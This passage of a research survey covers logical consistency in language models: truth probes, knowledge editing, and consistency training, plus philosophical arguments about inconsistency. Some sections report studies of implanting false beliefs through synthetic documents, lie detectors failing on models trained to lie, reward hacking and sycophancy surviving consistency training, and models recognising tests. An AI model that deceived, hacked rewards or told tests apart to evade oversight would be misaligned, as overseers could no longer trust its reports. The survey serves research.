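The consistency loss may explain little of CCS's success. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most and does not use consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracy alone would explain. This suggests that CCS mostly finds the most prominent feature in the pairs, which is sometimes truth.

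Adding more consistency checks to the loss would rule out features such as "Banana", but perhaps not features that represent other people's beliefs. Representing what Alice, a political group or a believer in astrology would say can help a model predict text, and their beliefs can be consistent too.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Probes trained with labels don't face quite the same problem, because the labels rule out features that don't match the truth. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that, in larger models, these probes work across a wider range of topics and sentence structures. But a probe can still learn a feature that merely correlates with truth in its training examples.

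Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this with negated statements. The probes they tested worked on ordinary statements but failed when the statements contained "not", according to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026).

Poulis and colleagues found that the failure depends on which layer of the model the probe uses. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the probes were nearly perfect on the plain sentences but got nearly all the negated ones wrong. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country belong together would produce this result, because "not" reverses the truth of the sentence without changing the pair. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain sentences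 handled both kinds. This fits the account by Yoon and colleagues, in which the effect of "not" takes several layers to reach the end of the prompt.

Probes trained on simple facts still worked much less well on statements that required counting or arithmetic, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report that probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, including logical and ethical ones, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. They conclude that models have some general truth representations and others that apply only to particular domains. Herrmann and Levinstein call the use of one representation across domains "uniformity" and expected real models to have it only in part.

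### Are truth representations stable?

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared how stable answers and probe judgments were in 21 open models. They asked the models to judge true statements, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", then asked again after adding 100 statements about invented places to the prompt. The median model withdrew about half of its correct judgments about cities. When the added statements were about fictional places that it had probably read about, such as Bikini Bottom, it withdrew 27%. Less than 2% of the probes' correct judgments about cities changed, and less than 8% changed in any of the three subjects tested.

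The two tests changed different things, so the results may not reflect a stable sense of truth beneath unstable answers. Dies and colleagues tested the answers by changing the prompt. They tested the probes by leaving the model's input alone and retraining the probe with the invented statements labelled as true. The low rates show that the boundary between true and untrue statements barely moves when the labels change, but not that the model's internal state stays the same when the prompt changes. The models could also answer "neither true nor false", which counted as a withdrawal and may seem more fitting after 100 statements about places that don't exist.

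Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, varied the text that came before a statement. The probe's reading of the statement often changed even when the added text had no bearing on its truth. They also shifted the model's representation of a premise along the direction that the probe used, and this influenced the probe's reading of a conclusion. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, but this second result suggests that the model used the information when drawing inferences.

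None of this yet lets a tester determine what a model believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) evaluated lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Activation-based detectors did much worse on these models than on models simply prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

### Changing one fact

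Knowledge editing changes what a model says about one fact, usually by altering a small part of its weights. If the model stores the fact once and derives the consequences from that stored copy, the edit should change the consequences too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the RippleEdits benchmark. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. After each edit, the model answers related questions, about 19 to 27 per edit on average.

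Cohen and colleagues counted only successful edits and only questions the model could answer before the edit. The table shows how often GPT-2 answered correctly after edits by three methods, MEND, ROME and MEMIT.

| What should be true after the edit | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carminowe's siblings include Prince | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
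| The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Prince's mother is the same as before | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The edits did carry over when the question used another name for the same person, such as Prince Roger Nelson. Accuracy on these questions was at least 86.8% for every model and method.

The last row shows that the edits also damaged most of the facts they should have left alone. A wrong answer about a consequence may therefore be due to the same damage, and not to the model storing each consequence separately, as the first three rows might suggest. If the model stored consequences separately, the old answer should survive the edit. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA, a newer model, and found the old answer in only about a fifth. In the rest, the model declined to answer or gave a wrong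 or irrelevant reply.

When editing one fact changes a linked answer, the change is not clear evidence of a logical connection. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that typical editing methods correctly update about 63% of the RippleEdits facts that should change but also disturb about 65% of those that should not. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) points out that an edit can spread to seemingly unrelated facts because the model represents them in similar ways. A useful editing test therefore has to compare changes in linked facts with changes in unlinked ones.

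Telling the model the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing its weights. When Cohen and colleagues began the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the changed fact, LLaMA's accuracy was on average 29 percentage points higher than when they edited its weights with ROME. But prompting leaves the stored fact unchanged, so it tests whether the model can reason from a premise it has just been given.

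### Edits that ignore "not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, applied two simple consistency checks to nine editing methods. In one example, an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but should not give that answer when the prompt ends in "is not".

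After a MEMIT edit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 98.2% of plain prompts from one data set and 69.4% of negated ones. Even when the edit was negative, such as "is not English", the model answered "English" to the plain prompt in 81.5% of cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits link a name to a word regardless of what the sentence means.

Editing may not be the only cause, since in tests by Yoon and colleagues the closely related Llama 3.1 8B made the same mistake without any edits. The failure also varied by data set. On another one, the edited model gave the new answer to 77.5% of plain prompts but only 6.2% of negated ones.

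Their other check was to ask the model whether the new fact was true. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5 7B completed 93.4% of the sentences in the first data set with the new answer, but judged only 37.3% of the completed statements to be true. An edit can change how a model completes a sentence without changing whether the model judges that sentence to be true.

### Implanting a fact with documents

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) discusses why it is not always obvious what should follow from an edit. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the year might be a different length, or something else might keep it the same. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by writing, for each false fact, a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned each description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles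 and textbook passages, and they trained Llama 3.3 70B on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method, synthetic document finetuning, with direct editing and persuasive prompts, using 24 false facts.

One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests went beyond asking for the temperature and had the model write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Documents and prompts each led the model to use most of the false facts in such tasks, but direct editing did not.

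Slocum and colleagues challenged models' false beliefs by telling them they had been trained on something false, asking them to criticize a text containing the false claim, and having another model argue with them for four turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept the false belief, but prompted models often gave it up. Longer reasoning made little difference to the document-trained models.

Training instilled the most implausible facts less firmly. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This is what one would expect if the training had left some of the model's earlier knowledge of gravity in place.

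Slocum and colleagues also used ordinary truth probes, which classified most of the false facts as true, whether the facts came from documents or prompts. Since prompted models often abandoned these facts when challenged, a "true" classification is weak evidence of a settled belief. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, they trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents differ from ordinary text in other ways, such as using more words that express surprise.

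These results do not show whether the model uses one representation of the baking temperature. The 40,000 documents describe many consequences of the false fact, so the model could have learned many linked answers separately.

Two later studies suggest that it need not learn them this way. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that models applied a fact more precisely after training on varied questions about it than after training on one repeated statement, even though the questions included no worked applications.

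In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on documents about as many as 10,000 false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put a new false fact in the tag. On simple questions, the model acted on the new fact without attributing it to the prompt 86% of the time, up from 9% before training. For most kinds of fact, it answered questions about indirect consequences nearly as well as a model trained on thousands of documents about that one fact. It had seen no documents about the new fact, so it must have worked out the consequences from the statement in the prompt and its general knowledge.

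Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms appeared when the original model processed a false fact, but hardly appeared when the trained model did. Pushback still weakened the trained model's belief more easily than that of a model trained on documents about the fact. Sutradhar and Roger improved some results by also rewarding the model for not mentioning the tag, but they warn that this makes the behavioral tests harder to trust because it directly trains the model on part of what the tests measure.

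### Facts learned in ordinary training

A model that draws many answers from one sentence in its prompt may still store the facts from its original training in several places. To look for this, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested 230 facts, such as the capitals of countries, at 105 points during the training of OLMo 3 7B. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true/false statements.

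If all the formats draw on one stored fact, a model that reliably answers a question about that fact in one format should also do so in any other format it has learned. This prediction failed in 47.9% of the testable cases. But Elhelo and colleagues counted a format as learned once the model answered reliably for a quarter of the facts, so some failures may only mean the model was still learning the format. That explanation works less well for the finished model, where some facts were still unusually easy or hard in particular formats.

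They then searched other models for small sets of components that mattered for only one fact in one format. For facts about official languages in OLMo 2 7B, disabling such a set reduced accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%.

Elhelo and colleagues see this as evidence that the model encodes the same fact separately for different formats. The model could also store the fact once and retrieve it through separate components, since disabling one component would leave the others working. In either case, a model could produce a fact in one format but fail to produce it in another.

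Step-by-step reasoning seems to draw on several of these encodings or routes. When Elhelo and colleagues disabled the components for one format, reasoning recovered most of the lost accuracy. When they disabled the components for the other formats, accuracy fell more for answers with reasoning than for direct answers. A model that reasons first may therefore answer consistently even if it has no single representation of the fact.

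## Training models to be consistent

A developer can deal with contradictions by changing a model's answers after it gives them, or by training the model to contradict itself less. Changing the answers doesn't alter the model, so the contradictions return whenever that step isn't running. Because training alters the model itself, it also affects answers to questions that nobody checked.

Neither approach guarantees more accurate answers. A contradictory pair of yes/no answers contains one error, and changing either answer makes the pair consistent but leaves both answers right or both wrong. Removing the contradictions from 60 such pairs could therefore change the number of errors from 60 to anywhere between 0 and 120.

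### Repairing answers

BeliefBank (2021), an early repair system, kept a memory of a model's answers and revised those that clashed with the rest. ConCoRD (2022) collected several possible answers to each question, used a second model to judge which conflicted, and chose the most consistent combination. ArbitrageForecaster does something similar with probabilities.

*Logical Consistency Under Pressure* proposes a newer method, consistency-guided decoding, which needs no training and works with any model. It uses natural language inference (judging whether one sentence supports or contradicts another) to find conflicts between answers, then repairs them. Across 17 models, the method raised the set-level score on ConsistencyBench by an average of 6.6 percentage points, and by 19.7 points for GPT-4o. Accuracy also rose by an average of 2.8 points, so the repairs corrected more answers than they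 made wrong.

The gain in accuracy could explain most of the gain in consistency. Suppose a model makes errors independently and passes a set only if every answer is right. If its accuracy is 83%, a gain of 2.8 points would raise its set-level score by nearly 7 points. If its accuracy is 70%, the same gain would raise the score by about 4 points.

Huang and colleagues use a narrower rule for questions answered "true", "false" or "unknown". If a hypothesis is true, its negation must be false, and if one is unknown, so is the other. This rule is exact, while a model that judges whether two sentences conflict can make mistakes.

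### Labels that fit together

Consistency can also help produce training data. Developers usually need people to label examples as right or wrong, which is difficult for tasks beyond human ability. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had models label the examples themselves, using a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). They started with pretrained models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants.

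ICM searches for a good set of labels, $D$, in which each claim $x_i$ has a label $y_i$, such as "true" or "false". It first measures mutual predictability, or how well the model can predict each label from all the others:

$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big).$$

To calculate each term, the model reads the other claims and their labels, then gives a probability for the missing label. The total is high when the labels follow a concept the model already has, such as whether a calculation is correct. Random labels score badly because they don't help the model predict one another.

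But labelling every claim "true" would make each label very easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts the number of logical conflicts, $\mathcal{I}(D)$:

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. For math problems, the rule is that two different answers to the same problem can't both be true. For comparisons, "A is better than B" conflicts with "B is better than A".

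Suppose there are two math problems, each with two different proposed answers, and $\alpha$ is 1. If the model predicts each correct label with probability 0.9, the correct labels score −0.42. If all four answers are instead labeled "true" and the model predicts each label with probability 0.99, mutual predictability rises to −0.04. But each problem now has a pair of conflicting labels, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the total score falls to −4.04.

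The rule for math problems doesn't exclude labelling everything "false", since two different answers can both be wrong. Something else must keep the search from that outcome, perhaps the random labels it starts with. The rule for comparisons excludes labelling everything "true" or everything "false", provided that there are no ties.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

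1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and resolve any conflicts.
2. Pick another claim, favoring those related to claims that already have labels, and give it the label the model considers most probable.
3. If the new label conflicts with an old one, try every consistent combination for the two claims and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the change in the score and $T$ shrinks as the search continues.

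ICM repeats steps 2 to 4 and can revise earlier labels. It resolves conflicts before deciding whether to keep a change, because otherwise it might reject a correct new label for conflicting with a wrong old one.

### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama 3 models on the labels. On math solutions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the models did about as well as when trained on the correct labels. On Alpaca, which asks which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, they did better than models trained on human labels. But each human label came from one person, while the answer key used the majority view of four, so noise in individual judgments may have given ICM an advantage.

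In another test, the model had to identify which of two blog posts was written by a man. ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while people were right about 60% of the time. The people's labels were perfectly consistent with one another, so logical consistency did not make them accurate.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They asked the model to pick the better of two poems but, without telling it, counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems suggested that preference.

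They also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic model scored its replies. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on math and coding.

### When coherence should improve accuracy

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of why methods like ICM can work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability. For questions $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$ and answers $a_1, a_2, a_3, \dots$, it is

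$$\log_2 p(a_1 \mid s_1) + \log_2 p(a_2 \mid s_2, a_1) + \log_2 p(a_3 \mid s_3, a_1, a_2) + \cdots$$

A set of answers is coherent if each answer is unsurprising given the earlier questions and answers. ICM similarly measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others.

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem covers learning from a limited number of correct labels and many unlabelled questions. The learner looks for answers that match the known labels, but is penalized for answers that are improbable under some prior distribution. They prove that the prior closest to the distribution that produces the true answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation in practice.

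Coherence should therefore improve accuracy when pretraining already approximates the truth. This fits ICM's success with math and its failure with the sun poems. It also implies that a model with a systematic misconception could become more coherent by extending the mistake to related answers. The theorem doesn't cover learning without any correct labels, as in ICM. Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture for that case.

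### Training on relations between answers

ICM uses consistency to choose labels, then trains on each example separately. Pres and colleagues propose making the relation between answers part of the training objective. Their consistency function $\phi$ is 0 if two answers are related as they should be and −1 if they are not. One way to use it is to choose the model's parameters $\theta$ to maximize

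$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is an ordinary training objective that rewards good individual answers, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to consistency.

Suppose a model says "true" 90% of the time both when asked if an albatross is an organism and when asked if it is not. Its two verdicts will match in 82% of pairs, so the average of $\phi$ is −0.82. Training could raise this to 0 by making the model always get both questions right or always get both wrong, so the ordinary objective is included to favor the right answers. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) applies the same idea to images, rewarding both accuracy and agreement between answers to logically equivalent questions about the same picture.

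Pres and colleagues argue that this approach could address several problems at once. For example, a sycophantic model changes its answer to match the user's opinion, which violates invariance. The same kind of objective could also make a model's descriptions of its own behavior match what it does.

One of several objections that Pres and colleagues discuss is that developers still have to specify the right relations. They reply that judging whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right answer, and that language models can do the judging and generate related questions. But the false alarms that Cho and colleagues found in automatically generated tests suggest that the models' judgments and questions would need careful checking. Errors matter more in training than in testing, because a faulty rule teaches the model to make mistakes instead of just producing a misleading score.

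A model might also avoid contradictions by giving vague or overly cautious answers, which is another reason to keep rewarding useful individual answers. And it might become too rigid when the context should affect its answer. Pres and colleagues consider it an open question when this would happen, and say they do not want models to be perfectly consistent.

Some objections concern safety. People who judge whether a model's explanations match its behavior may accept explanations that only sound plausible. Strong pressure to be consistent across many situations might also lead a model to develop a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize when it is being tested and pursue long-term goals. Pres and colleagues think models that describe themselves accurately would be easier to oversee. That benefit depends on the descriptions being honest, and they acknowledge that consistency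 alone does not guarantee honesty.

### Side effects

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what consistency training does to models that already behave badly. They trained open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to create 108 deliberately misaligned ones, each with one of four problems:

- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that works only on the known test cases.
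- Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that results from narrow training, such as training on risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.
- Spurious correlations are misleading cues, such as a link between the word "ambiance" and a restaurant's rating.

They then applied seven methods. In five, the model generates its own training examples, for instance by choosing the most confident of three replies or revising a draft. The other two train the model to treat a prompt with a misleading hint like the same prompt without it. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) does this by matching the model's replies, and activation consistency training (ACT) by matching its internal activations. The table shows how often each problem decreased, with the average change in percentage points in parentheses.

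| Problem | All seven methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% of runs | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. Much of the reduction in reward hacking came from ACT and BCT. Judging by the numbers of runs, the other five methods together reduced it only about 53% of the time.

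Africa and Mani also derived a condition for methods that generate several replies and keep the highest-scoring one. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that a reply with score $s$ is misaligned. If $\eta$ rises with the score, choosing the top reply makes misalignment more common, and considering more replies strengthens the effect. If $\eta$ falls, the opposite happens. For example, suppose 40% of a model's replies are sycophantic and these always score higher than the others. The highest-scoring of three replies will then be sycophantic whenever at least one of the three is, which happens $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 78%, of the time.

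In the experiments, $\eta$ was nearly flat in most cases, so the choice between replies can't explain most of the changes. Africa and Mani instead attribute them to training on text the model has generated, which may differ from its usual output. When they trained models on a single reply per prompt, with no selection, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy barely changed. Sycophancy rose by 7.8 points when the models revised their drafts first, so the extra steps do seem to affect it.

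They suggest that sycophancy is harder to remove because it is a stable habit. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. ACT and BCT have reduced sycophancy in ordinary models, which usually reply honestly when the prompt has no misleading hint. The models here were often sycophantic even without the hint, so training them to match their replies without it could reproduce the sycophancy.

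The risk may be smaller for finished assistants, because sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but hardly changed in the versions trained to follow instructions. None of the seven methods trained models on logical relations such as negation or contraposition, so the results don't show what that kind of training would do.

### A test on philosophical arguments

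Philosophical questions often have no agreed answer, but people can still agree that two versions of a question should get the same answer. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Redwood Research, ran a preliminary test of whether consistency could indicate philosophical competence and perhaps eventually serve as a training target.

He used LMCA, a set of critiques of arguments on topics such as philosophy and decision theory, with ratings by experts. Models wrote 398 slightly reworded critiques, and he approved each one by hand. He then had models rate the originals and the rewrites, typically 20 to 40 times each. If $X$ and $Y$ are a model's ratings of a critique and its rewrite, its inconsistency on that pair is

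$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Y])^2}{V},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. Without the division by $V$, a model could look consistent just by giving every critique about the same rating.

Across 32 models, inconsistency correlated at 0.38 with errors in ranking the critiques. This excludes one model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next worst. Including it reduced the correlation to 0.19, which was not statistically significant. The rank correlation fell only from 0.36 to 0.35, because it depends only on the models' order. As with forecasting, general ability could explain this link.

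Oesterheld considered a second test more important. He tested GPT-5 Nano with 116 randomly chosen combinations of prompt and temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. The correlation was 0.24, so differences in consistency accounted for only about 6% of the variation in errors. Measurement noise may have hidden a stronger relationship, but the correlation was just 0.027 in a similar test on Claude Haiku 3. Choosing the most consistent prompt is also only a crude substitute for training, so it is unclear whether training for consistency would make a model better at philosophy.

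Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) later released a larger consistency benchmark, ACCoRD, in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. Models wrote its nearly 14,000 checks, and the researchers approved 567 of them by hand. These make up 20% of the index, and LMCA makes up 60%. The researchers treat inconsistency as a sign of poor reasoning, but they report no correlation between the two scores.

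### Why a check loses value in training

Training a model to pass a consistency check gives it a way to pass without grounded reasoning. Suppose a grounded model would pass a contraposition check 95% of the time, and a model that relies on pattern completion would pass 40% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is grounded by about 2.4. If training teaches the second model to recognize contrapositives and repeat its answer to the original statement, both models may pass 95% of the time. A pass would then not help distinguish them.

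A violation of a sound check still proves an error, however the developer trained the model. Training weakens only the evidence from passing.

A similar problem can occur in neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes how these systems can satisfy the rules during training without learning the concepts the rules are about.

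Testers can recover some of the lost evidence by keeping certain checks out of training. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that learned to simulate 100 biased coins. For 50 of them, the model saw only sequences of flips, never the probability of heads. The researchers then rewarded it for stating probabilities that matched its own simulated flips on 40 of those coins, and held out the other ten. On the held-out coins, $R^2$, a measure of how well the stated probabilities matched the flips, rose from 0.24 to 0.64 (1 is a perfect match). A model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins scored 0.62. The benefit of consistency training therefore extended beyond the 40 coins the model practiced on.

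New questions of the types a model was trained on can't show whether it has learned only one kind of relation, so testers also need to hold out whole types of check. For example, they could train a model on paraphrases and implications and test it on contrapositives. The version of Llama 2 that Calanzone and colleagues trained on facts and implications still failed nearly every negation check.

A model can pass even held-out consistency checks and still have bad judgment. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B on the expert ratings in LMCA. The model kept its improvement on reworded critiques, which rules out memorized wording as the explanation. But its ratings had hardly changed under paraphrasing even before training, when it gave at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. After training, it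 gave none of them such a high rating. Because the model had been consistent all along, the researchers could detect this improvement only by comparing its ratings with the expert's, not by checking its consistency under paraphrasing.

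## Must a grounded reasoner be consistent?

There is a short argument that a grounded reasoner must be consistent. Facts do not contradict one another, and a grounded reasoner's answers follow the facts, so neither do its answers.

If being grounded means that every answer matches the facts, a grounded reasoner must be consistent, but this definition covers only a reasoner that never makes a mistake. A system can be very good at tracking something without being consistent about it. For example, the best chess engines give conflicting scores to equivalent positions and still beat every human.

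If "follow" means that answers usually match the facts, the argument only limits how often a reasoner can contradict itself. Every contradiction involves at least one wrong answer, so a reasoner that gets 5% of answers wrong can contradict itself on at most 10% of pairs made up of a question and its negation, and on at most 20% of sets of four questions. For sets of 20, the limit reaches 100%.

This weaker version is true, but it depends entirely on accuracy. Grounded reasoning is a way of arriving at answers, and its definition doesn't set an error rate. A more useful question is which contradictions grounded reasoning could still produce.

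### The author who expects a mistake

Suppose an author believes every statement in a new book. Readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that this one contains at least one mistake, and says so in the preface. These beliefs can't all be true, and the author knows it. Yet each is reasonable, as Makinson (1965) argues in *The Paradox of the Preface*.

The author's confidence can be coherent. If the book makes 300 independent claims and the author is 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, so the author should be about 95% sure that the book contains a mistake. The contradiction appears only if the author plainly asserts every claim and also asserts that the book contains a mistake.

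An author who has coherent probabilities and asserts only very probable statements can't assert a small inconsistent set. When $n$ statements can't all be true, at least one must be false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1. At least one statement must then have a probability of $1 - 1/n$ or less. If the author asserts only what is at least 99% probable, an inconsistent set of assertions must contain at least 100 statements.

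The preface paradox therefore doesn't excuse the albatross answers. With only two statements, one of them must have a probability of 50% or less.

Uncertainty can excuse some contradictions in larger sets of answers when a test demands a yes or no to every question. Suppose one of three equally likely suspects stole a painting. The best answer to whether any particular suspect did it is "no", and the right answer to whether one of the three did is "yes". These four answers can't all be true, so a consistency check correctly finds an error, even though the reasoning was sound. A tester can avoid this problem by asking for probabilities or allowing "don't know".

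Philosophers disagree about whether the author's beliefs are rational as a set. Makinson tentatively answered that they are not, even though each belief is rational by itself, and admitted that this conclusion might be unwelcome. He later accepted, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and proposed criteria for when to keep them. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991) defends the intermediate position that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements unless they know it is inconsistent.

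Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, denies that the example shows a conflict between rationality and consistency. He argues that real authors don't keep all their beliefs in a single system, so the demand for overall consistency doesn't apply to them. He adds that an ideal author, who had every claim and its justification in mind, would have no reason to write the preface. This last step is doubtful, because an author who remembered all 300 claims perfectly but was only 99% sure of each should still expect a mistake.

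### Consequences that nobody can work out

A reasoner may also contradict itself because it hasn't worked out what its beliefs imply. Logical omniscience means knowing every logical consequence of what one knows. The logician Jaakko Hintikka's influential models of knowledge seemed to require it, but he called the assumption "obviously mistaken" in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1989). Hoek points out in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* that a logically omniscient person would have no use for a calculator.

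Hoek also gives an everyday example of how such limits lead to inconsistency. Joe knows he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is on Wednesday, but he hasn't connected the two facts. His diary is empty for Wednesday evening, so he believes he is free then.

Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argues that having beliefs requires removing some inconsistencies but not all of them. No creature with limited time and memory could find them all, even if it had the resources of the galaxy. Trying would also be irrational, because the creature would have more urgent things to do. But if people tolerated every inconsistency, knowing what they believed wouldn't help anyone predict their behavior, since they might also believe the opposite and act on that.

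Cherniak judges a missed inference partly by its difficulty. Contraposition is normally easy, so missing it is worse than missing a long proof. It also matters whether the person has the relevant beliefs in mind at the same time. Someone who is thinking both that trumpet playing angers the landlord and that they are playing the trumpet right now should conclude that they are angering the landlord. Missing this is more excusable if they never considered the two beliefs together.

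Language models do badly by the first standard. In Gu and Chen's tests, GPT-5.4-mini failed more than a quarter of the contrapositive checks, which are far too simple for a lack of computing power to explain the failures. By the second standard, models' inconsistency is easier to excuse than people's, because a model that answers each question in a separate conversation never considers its answers together.

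### Beliefs in separate compartments

The philosopher David Lewis described one of his own inconsistencies in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs couldn't all be true. But he used different beliefs in different situations and never all of them at once. When he put them together, he concluded that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

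Keeping the beliefs apart also stopped Lewis from drawing arbitrary conclusions. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so if he had reasoned from all three beliefs together, he could have derived anything. He thought that other inconsistent bodies of information, such as databases, could be divided up to prevent the same problem.

This objection challenges the assumption that a reasoner draws all its answers from one body of information. Each of Lewis's compartments could be consistent and respond to evidence, even though the whole was inconsistent. A language model that retrieves different information for different questions could be compartmentalized in the same way.

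Hoek objects that this account lets a person believe something in one compartment and its negation in another, so learning what people believe would no longer tell us what they do not believe. Similarly, anyone could explain away a language model's albatross answers by assigning them to different compartments. The explanation is useful only if it predicts which answers will conflict. For example, Elhelo and colleagues found components that mattered for a fact in just one question format. If these formats are compartments, there should be more contradictions between formats than within them.

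### When the description changes the choice

People can also reverse a choice when only its description changes. In the best-known experiment from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), 152 students chose between two responses to a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. 72% of the students chose the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same options, described by how many people would die. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would. Only 22% of these students chose the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

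Each student saw only one version, so the experiment didn't show any individual contradicting themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently depending on the version they saw.

These results are evidence that rewording a question can change a competent person's answer. They are weaker evidence about factual questions, because the students were expressing a preference and no fact settles which option is better. A person could know everything about the disease and still be swayed by the wording. The two versions also may not be fully equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated.

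Another of their experiments shows that seeing two questions together may not be enough to prevent a bad combination of answers. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions and told them to examine both before choosing:

- Most people (84%) preferred a sure gain of \$240 to a 25% chance of gaining \$1,000.
- Most people (87%) preferred a 75% chance of losing \$1,000 to a sure loss of \$750.

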